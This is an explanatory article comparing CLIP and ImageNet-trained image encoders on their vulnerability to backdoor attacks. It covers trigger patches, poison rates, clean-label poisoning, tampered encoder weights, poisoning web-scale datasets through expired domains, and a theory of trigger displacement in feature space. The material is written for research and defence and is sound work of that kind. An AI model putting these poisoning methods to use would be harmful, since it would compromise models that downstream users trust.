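# How the choice of pre-trained image encoder affects vulnerability to backdoor attacks

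## Pre-trained image encoders and the three ways a backdoor gets in

An image encoder, or backbone, is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A good encoder places images of similar things close together in its feature space, the space that contains these vectors. Training an encoder from scratch takes more images and computing power than most people have, so developers usually download a finished one and build their own classifier or robot on top of it. Many available encoders were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people sorted into classes. Another popular choice is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web.

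Using someone else's encoder means trusting their training data and the file they distribute. An attacker with access to either can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Whether such an attack is easier with CLIP or with an ImageNet encoder depends on where the attacker gets in. Published comparisons tend to change several things besides the encoder's training, so the effect of that training is hard to isolate.

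### From feature vector to prediction

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, write the finished classifier as $h(x) = f(g(x))$, where $x$ is the image, $g$ the encoder and $f$ a small classifier on top. The arrangement that takes the least compute freezes the encoder, so training adjusts only $f$. If $f$ is linear, it holds one weight vector and one constant per class. It takes the inner product of each vector with $g(x)$, adds that class's constant, and picks the class with the highest total. Researchers call this setup a linear probe.

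Fine-tuning also updates the weights of $g$, which changes the feature space. A learned visual prompt is a compromise that keeps the encoder frozen but trains a small addition to its input, such as a border of pixels around every image or a few extra vectors that the network processes along with the image.

A user can also build a classifier from CLIP without any training images, because CLIP comes with a text encoder whose vectors are in the same space as the image vectors. In this method, called zero-shot classification, the user writes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each class, and the system picks the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021), which introduced CLIP, points out that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of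 a linear classifier. Zero-shot CLIP and a linear probe on CLIP therefore have the same form but get their class vectors from different places. However, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) reports that a backdoor could work against zero-shot classification but fail against a linear probe on the same encoder, and leaves the reason open.

### Labels against captions

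The standard ImageNet encoder is ResNet-50, introduced by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and trained on 1.28 million labeled images in 1,000 classes. Its last layer has 1,000 outputs, one per class, and training raises the probability of the correct class. To use the network as an encoder, people remove that layer and keep the 2,048 numbers that feed into it. Training with labels shapes those numbers only to help distinguish the 1,000 classes.

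For CLIP, OpenAI collected 400 million image-caption pairs by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. There are no classes. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs and adjusts both encoders so that each image matches its own caption better than anyone else's. Let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector of caption $j$, both projected into the shared space and scaled to length 1, so that $u_i \cdot v_j$ is their cosine similarity. Write $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$. The loss is then

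$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption of image $i$ among all $N$ captions. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it assigns to the true image for caption $i$ among all $N$ images. Averaging the two directions makes the loss symmetric. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. It is learned along with the model's weights, starting from 0.07, and OpenAI capped $1/\tau$ at 100 to keep training stable. With OpenAI's batch size of 32,768, each image has one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

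An attacker can exploit this process by adding altered image-caption pairs to the training data. If many images with a small sticker (the trigger) have captions about basketball, for example, training reduces the loss by moving the vectors of stickered images towards those of the basketball captions. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, describe the result as a shortcut in the feature space. Clean images keep their normal vectors, while images with the trigger get vectors close to that of the attacker's caption.

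### ResNet and vision transformer

A ResNet is a convolutional network that slides small filters, mostly 3×3, over the image and applies the same filter at every position. Each early feature therefore depends on a small neighbourhood, and later layers combine these features into larger shapes. He and colleagues added a shortcut around every few layers, so that a block with input $x$ outputs $F(x) + x$ and its layers learn only the correction $F$. Without shortcuts, increasing the depth from 18 to 34 layers raised the error on ImageNet from 27.9% to 28.5%. Adding shortcuts to the 34-layer network reduced its error to 25.0%. ResNet-50 finishes by averaging its features over a 7×7 grid of positions.

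*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds a code for the patch's position. A 224×224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. The network then applies layers of self-attention, in which every patch's vector takes in a weighted mix of all the others. One extra vector, the class token, passes through the layers with the patches, and its final state serves as the feature vector. A patch in the corner can therefore influence the output from the first layer. However, a ViT has to learn from data much of what a convolutional network has built in. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization, ViTs scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. With 14 to 300 million training images, they matched or outperformed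 the ResNets.

### A patch in the corner

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoors of this kind. The easiest version to follow is the reproduction in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), which uses CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker picks a target class, for instance "bird", stamps a black-and-white 3×3 pattern in the corner of 75 randomly chosen photographs, and changes their labels to "bird". The victim then trains a network on the whole set in the usual way. The trained network still recognises ordinary cats and trucks, but it is likely to label a truck as "bird" if the photograph has the pattern stamped on it.

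The pattern is the trigger. The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, here 75 in 50,000, or 0.15%. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[h(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

where $T$ stamps the trigger on image $x$, $y$ is the true class of $x$, and $h$ here stands for the class that the network picks. Clean accuracy is ordinary accuracy on images without the trigger. An attacker wants it to stay where it was, since a drop would give the game away. In the best-known experiment by Gu and colleagues, a yellow square on a stop sign made the network read 90% of stop signs as speed limits, while average accuracy on clean signs went from 90.0% to 89.3%.

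*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) gives 1% to 10% as the poison rate usually needed to backdoor a model in supervised training, well above the 0.15% that sufficed on CIFAR-10. The number of altered examples also depends on the size of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis backdoored a CLIP model by poisoning 0.01% of its training data, which amounted to 300 of 3 million pairs, four times as many altered images as in the CIFAR-10 example.

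A relabelled image, such as a truck labelled "bird", looks wrong to anyone who checks. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels alone. When Turner and colleagues only stamped the pattern on a quarter of the target class's images, the ASR passed 50% for just one of the ten classes. The network could already recognise a bird from its normal features, so training had little to gain from the pattern. When they first distorted the images slightly to make the bird harder to recognise, 75 correctly labelled images were enough to pass 50% on half the classes. Even so, clean-label attacks in general need a higher poison rate and reach a lower ASR, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) rates clean-label poisons as far harder to detect, since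 checks for mismatched labels find nothing.

### Three points of entry

In the first case, the encoder is clean and the attacker poisons the downstream training data, the smaller set that the user collects for the task. If the encoder stays frozen, the attacker cannot change the feature space, so a backdoor can form only if the encoder already gives triggered images vectors that the classifier on top can tell apart from the rest. Encoders often do. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, where training mainly adjusted the classifier and a patch trigger sat on 20% of the target class's images, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 92%. Whether CLIP is more vulnerable to this kind of attack therefore depends on whether its feature space registers the trigger more strongly than an ImageNet encoder's does. If the user fine-tunes the encoder instead of freezing it, the poisoned data can also reshape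 the feature space. Zero-shot classification has no downstream training data to poison.

The risk also depends on what the attacker knows about the encoder. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker who poisons downstream data does not know which encoder the user has. But Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) note in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that most people start from a handful of standard public models, so an attacker can collect those and craft clean-label images that fool all of them. The attacks they describe target a single test image and use no trigger, but the same reasoning applies to any poison computed in a known feature space, so a popular encoder is a better target regardless of its features.

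The attacker may instead poison the pre-training data, which is practical for web-scale collections. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how someone can take over expired web domains that a dataset still links to, so that later downloads contain different images from the ones the curators listed. The attacker doesn't control what others later build on the encoder. In a labelled dataset, an attacker can assign the wrong class to an image directly, but in a captioned one, as Carlini and Terzis explain, the attacker can only try to shift the image's vector in the hope that a later classifier will mislabel the image. A fair comparison of training methods and ways of collecting data has to train encoders from scratch on poisoned data, because testing OpenAI's finished CLIP model can't show how those choices affect vulnerability to this attack.

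Finally, the attacker can alter a finished encoder's weights and publish the result for download, as Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) did with CLIP and other encoders in *BadEncoder*. The attacker then shapes the feature space directly, so it matters much less how strongly the original encoder responded to the trigger. An encoder that barely responded to small patches would resist poisoned downstream data but might be no safer against someone who edits its weights. Encoders can still be compared on how much clean accuracy suffers, whether a scan can find the backdoor, and whether the backdoor survives the user's own training. Gu and colleagues tested survival by taking a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and retraining its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new classifier scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

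Researchers do not always distinguish between these cases. Zhang and colleagues group poisoned pre-training data with tampered weights, which makes sense for a user who receives a bad encoder either way. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy motivate their work with poisoned pre-training, but their experiments fine-tune a trained CLIP encoder on data with the trigger in 10% of it. This is much closer to a tampered release.

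### What changes along with the name

Even with the point of entry fixed, swapping "ImageNet ResNet-50" for "CLIP" changes more than one thing. Radford and colleagues say as much about their own accuracy comparisons, where architecture, data and computing power all differed along with the form of supervision. The usual suspects are these:

- Data size. OpenAI's CLIP had about 300 times as many training images as the ImageNet ResNet-50. But many poisoning studies train a small CLIP of their own: the one in *CleanCLIP* (2023) had 3 million pairs. Cost explains a lot of this, since testing just three poison rates at that scale took Carlini and Terzis roughly 10,000 GPU-hours.
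- Data source. Radford and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 on equally large samples from two caption collections. Average accuracy hardly differed, yet a linear probe for car models scored 50.3% with one collection and 31.4% with the other.
- Text supervision. Captions mention actions, proper names and much else, where ImageNet's 1,000 labels are all common nouns. Isolating this factor would take the same images, once with labels and once with captions.
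- Architecture. OpenAI trained CLIP with five ResNets and three ViTs. Its ResNet-50 is not quite the ImageNet one either, because it replaces the final averaging step with a layer of attention, among other changes.
- Parameter count. The Base size of ViT has 86 million parameters and the Large size 307 million, and OpenAI trained CLIP at both sizes.

Encoders also differ in clean accuracy, and which one does better depends on the dataset. Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear probe on ResNet-50 features over 27 datasets. CLIP was more accurate on 16, leading by more than 20 points on cars and food, but it trailed by more than 10 on flowers and aircraft. Some of a weak classifier's ordinary mistakes put triggered images into the target class even without a backdoor. The trigger itself can also cause mistakes. In the Swedish test, a network with no backdoor lost 2.5 points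 of accuracy when the same stickers appeared on the signs, while the backdoored one lost 13.3. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the same measurement on a clean model.

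## Theory: what sets the cost of implanting a trigger in a feature space

With a frozen encoder, the attack depends on how far the trigger moves an image's vector. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) use a model simple enough to solve exactly and derive a formula for how large this shift must be for a given number of poisoned examples. They did not study pre-trained encoders, so applying their result to CLIP and ImageNet encoders below is an inference.

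### A model with an exact solution

The model has two Gaussian classes of equal size, the source class centred at $\mu$ and the target class centred at $-\mu$. They share a within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much points of the same class vary in each direction. The attacker picks a unit vector $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, adds $\alpha v$ to a fraction $\pi$ of the source class, and relabels those points as the target class. At test time the attacker adds the same $\alpha v$ to ordinary source-class points.

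This $\pi$ counts only the source class, so a $\pi$ of 10% is a poison rate of 5%.

Two numbers carry most of the geometry:

$$S=\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu},\qquad T=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

$S$ is the distance from a class centre to the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations of the noise. The best clean classifier has accuracy $\Phi(S)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, so $S=2$ gives 97.7% accuracy. $T$ is the length of the trigger direction $v$ in the same units, and is unrelated to the stamping function $T(x)$ of the previous section. If the noise along $v$ is independent of the noise in other directions and has standard deviation $s$, then $T=1/s$. The trigger displacement $A=\alpha T$ is the number of standard deviations the trigger moves a point.

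By this formula, $T$ is large along directions in which the data vary little. Seddik and Seddik mistakenly write the opposite, that $T$ is large along directions in which the data already vary and that such triggers are easier to implant. Two separate proofs support the formula. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, show that for Gaussian classes the best trigger of a given length lies along the direction of smallest variance. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, prove the same for linear models with squared loss and observe the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes.

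### Frozen features against trainable ones

Seddik and Seddik's classifier is a single quadratic neuron,

$$f(x)=w^\top x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2+c,$$

and the sign of $f$ decides the class. Training minimises the squared difference between $f(x)$ and the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$. With $\beta=0$ this is a linear classifier on fixed features. With $\beta$ free and $u$ adapted to the data, the neuron has learned one feature of its own.

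When the encoder is frozen, the poisoned points look like the source class except for a shift of $A$, but are labeled as the target class. Least squares reduces the error by tilting $w$ slightly against the trigger direction. The tilt grows with both the number of poisoned points and the size of their shift, so it is proportional to $\pi A$. At test time, the trigger moves a point by $A$ along that direction, which changes the output by an amount proportional to $A\times\pi A=\pi A^2$. To keep the same ASR with fewer poisons, the attacker has to hold $\pi A^2$ constant, so $\alpha$ must scale as $\pi^{-1/2}$, which means that a hundredth of the poisons requires a trigger ten times as strong.

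A trainable neuron can also use the square of a point's position along the trigger direction. This square is about $A^2$ on a poisoned point, so training sets $\beta$ in proportion to $\pi A^2$. A triggered test point has the same square, so the output changes by about $\pi A^4$. The required $\alpha$ now grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, so with a hundredth as many poisons, the trigger must be about 3.2 times as strong.

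These relations between $\alpha$ and $\pi$ are the attacker's budget curves. For small $\pi$, large $A$ and a trigger that doesn't overlap with the class difference, the success rate is

$$\text{ASR}\approx\Phi\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\,r\right),\qquad r=\begin{cases}\dfrac{e}{e+2}, & e=\pi A^2 \quad\text{(frozen)}\\[2ex]\dfrac{q}{q+4}, & q=\pi A^4 \quad\text{(trainable)}\end{cases}$$

Since $r$ never exceeds 1, both cases have the same ceiling, 99.4% for $S=2$, but feature learning reaches it with less poison. Clean accuracy does not help the defender in either case, because to first order in $\pi$ the poison raises accuracy on one clean class exactly as much as it lowers accuracy on the other.

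The trainable case is somewhat idealised, because Seddik and Seddik give the neuron the direction $u$ that overlaps most with the trigger. When they trained all the parameters together, the learned direction had 95% of the maximum overlap at $A=4$ and 64% at $A=16$, and the ASR stayed within 3 points of the best achievable. The law more favourable to the attacker applies once the overlap passes roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of its maximum, which is 32% for $\pi=1\%$. A random direction in a space of 768 dimensions (the size of CLIP ViT-L/14's output) typically overlaps by about 4%, so a random feature that stays frozen helps the attacker very little.

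For someone building on a downloaded encoder, this suggests that fine-tuning on poisoned data is riskier than fitting a linear probe to it. But one quadratic neuron is much simpler than a ResNet or a ViT, so experiments on retraining more or fewer layers are a better guide to the size of the effect. Freezing the encoder also doesn't guarantee that the law less favorable to the attacker applies, because a small neural network used in place of the linear classifier can learn a trigger detector from the frozen features.

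### How far the checks go

Seddik and Seddik tested their theory on MNIST (handwritten digits, 3 against 8), Fashion-MNIST (pullovers against coats) and CIFAR-10 (ships against birds). They varied $\pi$ from 1% to 36% and searched for the smallest $\alpha$ that reached an ASR of 60% or 90%. The fitted exponents were near $-1/2$ for the linear model and $-1/4$ for the quadratic neuron, as predicted.

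However, Seddik and Seddik estimated the class means and covariance from each dataset, then trained on 10,000 points drawn from the corresponding Gaussians instead of on real images. The results confirm the algebra for realistic covariances, but they can't show whether real images depart from the Gaussian model in a way that matters. For the trigger, they chose the direction of largest variance, which according to the formula is the hardest for an attacker to use.

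In Seddik and Seddik's MNIST experiment, with $\pi=1\%$ and $\alpha=1$, the ASR was 97% with feature learning and 15% without. This gap is hard to interpret because clean accuracy also differed (97% against 85%). The theory predicts no such difference, so the models must differ in more than their response to the trigger. The purely synthetic data make a fairer test because both models had 93% clean accuracy. At $\pi=1\%$ and $\alpha=5$, the ASR on these data was 70% with feature learning and 33% without. They also trained an ordinary neural network in two ways, one that lets its features adapt and one that effectively freezes them. The adaptive version needed a smaller trigger at every poison fraction.

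Flynn and colleagues trained logistic regression on real images from two CIFAR-10 classes and on Gaussian data with the same means and covariance, and the results nearly coincided. They also found that if the test-time trigger has a fixed strength, like a sticker of a certain size on a road sign, strengthening the trigger in the training data first raises the attack's success and then lowers it. Very strong triggers make the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the classifier needs only a slight tilt to fit them. Seddik and Seddik's linear solution behaves the same way. For small $\pi$, the tilt is proportional to $A/(1+\pi A^2/2)$, which peaks at $A=\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 6.3 for $\pi=5\%$.

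### Trigger displacement in a frozen encoder

A linear probe on a frozen encoder is the linear case with the feature vector $g(x)$ in place of $x$. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that the inputs in their theory may be the output of a network's feature extraction layer. The attacker then chooses a patch or a pattern in the image, and the encoder decides where it lands in feature space. Let $\delta$ be the average change in the feature vector when the trigger goes onto an image, and let $\Sigma$ now be the within-class covariance of clean feature vectors. The displacement and the poison fraction it calls for are

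$$A=\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta},\qquad \pi\approx\frac{e}{A^2}$$

where $e$ depends only on $S$ and the target ASR. For a target of 90%,

$$e=\frac{2\kappa}{1-\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{S\,(S+1.28)}{1+2S^2}.$$

With $S=2$, $e$ is about 5.4. If the trigger moves feature vectors by $A=10$ standard deviations, the attacker has to poison about 5.4% of the source class. If the same trigger gives $A=20$ with another encoder, about 1.3% is enough. Doubling the displacement cuts the number of poisoned images needed to a quarter, so the choice of encoder would affect vulnerability by changing $A$.

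The approximation is quite accurate at these values. With $S=2$, $A=10$ and $\pi=5.4\%$, Seddik and Seddik's exact linear solution gives an ASR just under 90% and lowers clean accuracy from 97.7% to 97.1%. Their exact solution for the trainable neuron gives the same result with a $\pi$ of only about 0.2%.

In this model, an encoder that separates the classes better is easier to backdoor. With $S=3$, clean accuracy is 99.9% but $e$ drops to about 4.2, so at $A=10$ the attacker needs 4.2% instead of 5.4%. The squared loss trains the classifier to output $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other however far apart they are, so the trigger has to bring the output from around $+1$ to below zero at any separation. When the classes are well separated, the output is less noisy, so once the average output for triggered images falls below zero, nearly all the individual outputs do too.

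*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) considers a linear classifier whose weights are limited to a size just large enough to separate the clean classes with the widest possible gap. If the trigger moves points by no more than the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean points, and there are enough poisoned examples, no classifier within the limit can fit the whole training set. The remaining training error is then a sign of poisoning. A feature space with wide gaps between classes could therefore protect a user who trains this way and checks the training error, at least against small triggers.

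### Spare directions and strong features

Manoj and Blum's main result is based on memorization capacity, their term for, roughly, the number of extra, irrelevant sets of inputs that a classifier can label arbitrarily without changing its answers on normal data. A backdoor is possible when this capacity is at least one for the triggers the attacker can use, and impossible when it is zero. For linear classifiers on data that fill only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d-s$, because each unused dimension can hold a trigger. If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, even a random direction works, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the data.

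In Seddik and Seddik's terms, an empty dimension has zero variance and infinite $T$. Wang and colleagues reach the same limit: where clean data do not vary, an arbitrarily small trigger succeeds. Directions in real feature spaces rarely have exactly zero variance, but many come close. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, estimate that the features of CLIP ViT-L/14 have an effective rank of 95 out of 768, meaning that about 95 directions carry most of the variation. For DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels or captions, they report 205. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) sets a cut-off on the variance and counts the directions below it as noise. Because $A$ also depends on $\delta$, a nearly empty direction is useless to an attacker if no practical patch moves the features along it. CLIP's lower effective rank is therefore not enough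 to show that it has more room for triggers than DINOv2.

The theories disagree about whether adding clean images makes a trigger harder to implant. According to the budget curves, if the user adds enough clean images to make the dataset ten times as large, the trigger must be 3.2 times as strong with frozen features and 1.8 times as strong with trainable ones. In Manoj and Blum's theory, the added images make no difference because only the number of poisoned examples counts. Their theory assumes a learner that fits every training example perfectly, whereas least squares allows errors on a few unusual points if that keeps the rest accurate. A linear probe with strong regularization, which penalises large weights, is probably closer to the least-squares case, while a large network fine-tuned until it makes no training errors is closer to Manoj and Blum's.

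In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) treat a trigger as a feature of the data, like fur or a blue sky. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example containing it changes the model's output on images with that feature. They argue that a trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one demonstration, they pasted hats onto ImageNet cats without changing the labels, and hats in other images then pushed the model's predictions towards "cat". In another, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a photograph made an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball".

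Seddik and Seddik's formula also applies to the tennis ball. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the class signal and the trigger, measured after rescaling the space so that the noise is equal in all directions. Without poisoning, the success rate is $\Phi(-S-A\rho)$. For $S=2$ and $A=10$, this rate is 90% when $\rho=-0.33$, which means the trigger points modestly towards the target class. An encoder that responds strongly to objects could therefore produce a high ASR for an object trigger without any backdoor, and measuring its $A$ alone would not detect this.

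### Measuring displacement in CLIP and ImageNet encoders

One can rank two encoders under this theory by computing $\delta$ and $\Sigma$ for each with the same images, classes and trigger, then comparing $A$, $S$ and $\rho$. Raw distance and cosine similarity between clean and triggered vectors are unsuitable because a shift of a given length could be half a standard deviation in one direction and twenty in another. Rescaling or rotating the feature space also leaves $A$ unchanged, so $A$ can be compared between a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and a ViT with 768. Researchers have measured the positions of poisoned images for some encoders, but usually in other units.

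The difficulty is in estimating $\Sigma^{-1}$ accurately. *A Hard-to-Beat Baseline for Training-free CLIP-based Adaptation* (2024) shows that estimating it for CLIP is practical, since its whole classifier is built from class means and one shared inverse covariance. But the inverse magnifies the directions with the least variance, which are the hardest to estimate. Ahnouch and Elaachak measured this effect for whitening, the rescaling that gives every direction unit variance. The leading directions account for 66–69% of the squared length in the raw features, but only 9–27% after whitening. An estimate of $A$ could largely reflect noise unless the covariance is computed from many images, separate from those used to measure the trigger.

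Regularization complicates the comparison further. Flynn and colleagues' result replaces the inverse covariance with $(\lambda I+\tau C)^{-1}$, where $C$ is the covariance, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and $\tau$ is a number that depends on the loss and the data. Once the variance in a direction is far below $\lambda/\tau$, lowering it further hardly helps the attacker. If two encoders output numbers on different scales, the same $\lambda$ puts more directions far below this threshold in one than in the other. A fair test would rescale the features or tune $\lambda$ separately for each encoder.

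Real features violate the Gaussian assumption. Across six encoders, Ahnouch and Elaachak found that the lengths of whitened vectors spread 5.9 to 7.6 times as widely as they would for Gaussian data with the same covariance. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) calls the normal distribution a crude approximation. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that lengths in classifiers' feature spaces vary too much both within and between classes, which is also evidence against a shared covariance. The resulting error may be limited for a linear probe, because least squares uses only means and covariances. The Gaussian assumption enters at the last step, when $\Phi$ converts a distance from the boundary into a percentage. So a large difference in $A$ between two encoders is probably meaningful, but a figure like "5.4% of the source class" is only a rough guide. The quadratic neuron also depends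 on higher moments, so its predictions are more sensitive to departures from the Gaussian.

The model's remaining simplifications are hard to correct for. It has two classes, whereas ImageNet has 1,000, and it uses squared loss, whereas most people use logistic regression. It also assumes that a trigger shifts every image by the same vector and that training data is unlimited. In Flynn and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, which had about one input dimension for every three training images, noise from the finite sample made up 20% of the variance in the classifier's output. A linear probe on ResNet-50 features with 1,000 training images has two dimensions per image, so the noise could matter much more, and its effect may differ for a 768-dimensional encoder.

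Ahnouch and Elaachak's six encoders are four CLIP models, DINOv2, and SigLIP, which is related to CLIP but uses a different loss. None was trained on ImageNet labels, so their measurements can't be used to compare these encoders with ones trained on those labels.

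## Image classifiers: the same poisoned data on ImageNet, Instagram and CLIP encoders

The most direct comparison of ImageNet encoders with CLIP comes from Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*. They used the same poisoned data on four frozen encoders, and the backdoor worked almost perfectly on all of them. When they made the attack harder, CLIP was usually the most vulnerable. But CLIP also differed from the other three in architecture, in clean accuracy and in how its outputs were converted to class labels, so its training on captions may have contributed little to its greater vulnerability.

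### One attack on four frozen encoders

In this attack, a user sends training images to a company that offers to adapt a public encoder to the user's task. The company, which is the attacker, trains a visual prompt and sends it back. The prompt here is a 30-pixel-wide border added to every 224×224 image. The encoder is clean and stays frozen, so the attacker can adjust only the border's 69,840 numbers. This is close to poisoning the downstream data, except that the attacker also runs the training.

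Two of the encoders are ResNet-50s. One was trained on standard ImageNet, and the other, BiT-M, was trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million labelled photos. The third is a ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network similar to ResNet, trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photos. The fourth is CLIP with a ViT-B/32, which divides images into patches of 32×32 pixels.

Huang and colleagues trained prompts for CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits from house numbers) and EuroSAT (satellite images of ten kinds of land). They stamped a small black-and-white square in the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images and gave these images the target label, which was "automobile" for CIFAR-10. The square was a sixteenth as wide as the image, or 2×2 pixels on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 4×4 on EuroSAT. The ASR was at least 99.5% for every encoder on every dataset, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points.

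Scores this close to the ceiling can't rank the encoders, and they owe something to the attacker's control of the training. The prompt minimises

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda L_{\text{poison}}$$

where each term is an average over its own set of images and $\lambda=1$. The poisoned images are a twentieth as numerous as the clean ones but count just as much. If the user had trained on the same images in the usual way, they would have had about a twentieth of the weight. A 5% poison rate is therefore a much stronger attack here than in a dataset that someone else trains on.

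The encoders began to differ in a harder version with three targets, each with its own trigger position and 2% of the data. On EuroSAT, the ASR was 78.5% for ResNet-50, 95.3% for the Instagram model, 99.0% for CLIP and 99.4% for BiT-M. ResNet-50's score was low mostly because of one target class, which had the fewest training images and an ASR of 47.1%.

### Moving the trigger to the centre

When placed at the centre of the image, the fixed black-and-white trigger worked well only on CLIP. On ResNet-50, the ASR depended heavily on the distance between the trigger and the prompt. A 4×4 trigger on a CIFAR-10 image reached 84.1% when it was 26 pixels from the border and 17.8% when it was 54 pixels away, with distances measured after enlarging the image to 224×224. At the centre, neither an 8×8 trigger nor a poison rate of 15% raised the ASR on ResNet-50 much above 33%. Giving the poisoned images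 more weight raised the ASR but substantially reduced clean accuracy.

Huang and colleagues then let the attacker optimise the trigger's pattern together with the prompt. The results on CIFAR-10, with the trigger at the centre and 5% poison, were as follows:

| Encoder | Clean accuracy, clean prompt | ASR, 2×2 trigger | ASR, 4×4 trigger | Same 4×4 trigger, clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 55.0% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 26.6% |
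| BiT-M (ImageNet-21K) | 61.9% | 87.7% | 96.4% | 27.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 (Instagram) | 64.2% | 61.7% | 93.0% | 17.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 92.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 10.0% |

The last column shows the trigger's effect without a backdoor. Huang and colleagues seem to count test images that already belong to the target class, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so 10% means that the trigger has no effect. On ResNet-50, the optimised trigger alone pushes some images into the target class, and the backdoored prompt adds only 35 points, compared with 90 on CLIP. The raw ASRs therefore understate the difference between the two encoders.

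More poison closes part of the gap. With the 2×2 trigger, going from 5% to 15% poison raised the ASR to 62.3% on ResNet-50, 94.5% on the Instagram model and 99.4% on BiT-M. With three times the poison, ResNet-50 was still far behind CLIP, and behind BiT-M too. The optimisation ran separately for each encoder, so the table compares the best attack found on each, not one identical trigger. However, CLIP also stood out with the fixed pattern at the centre, which was identical for all four encoders.

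### When the trigger is too small for CLIP

Huang and colleagues also varied the poison rate and the trigger size, with the trigger back in the corner. In most cases the ASR levelled off before the poison rate reached 3%, or once the trigger was 2×2. CLIP generally had a higher ASR than the other encoders for the same amount of poison. On EuroSAT, low poison rates were not enough for the attack to work on the other three, which Huang and colleagues attributed to the dataset's small size.

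The exception was small triggers. A 2×2 black-and-white trigger on EuroSAT gave CLIP an ASR of 13.8%, barely above the 11% for a clean prompt. An all-white trigger of the same size gave 98.7%. The 2×2 square covers a quarter of the area of the default trigger, and it becomes 7×7 pixels when the 64-pixel-wide EuroSAT image is enlarged.

Trigger displacement could account for this. The first layer of CLIP's transformer takes weighted sums of the pixels in each patch, using fixed weights. The light and dark cells of a fine pattern can largely cancel in such a sum, while the pixels of a white block add up. The white trigger would then move the feature vector much further. Nobody has measured the displacement of these two triggers, but it would be easy to do because the encoder is public and frozen.

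It is well established that trigger size matters a great deal for encoders trained on ImageNet labels. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored classifiers by transfer learning, with four architectures, four poison rates and, for patch triggers, three sizes, five positions and three colours. They found that size had more influence than the poison rate. The budget curves in the theory section show a similar pattern, since they square the displacement but not the poison rate. A ranking of encoders at one trigger size may not hold at another, and CLIP on EuroSAT went from almost immune to almost fully vulnerable when only the colours changed.

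### The capacity explanation

Huang and colleagues explain both findings by CLIP's high capacity. They argue that CLIP is better at learning the backdoor when the trigger is clear. When the trigger is small or complicated, they argue, the "backdoor quality" is poor, and CLIP learns little because its abilities depend more on the quality of its data than on the quantity.

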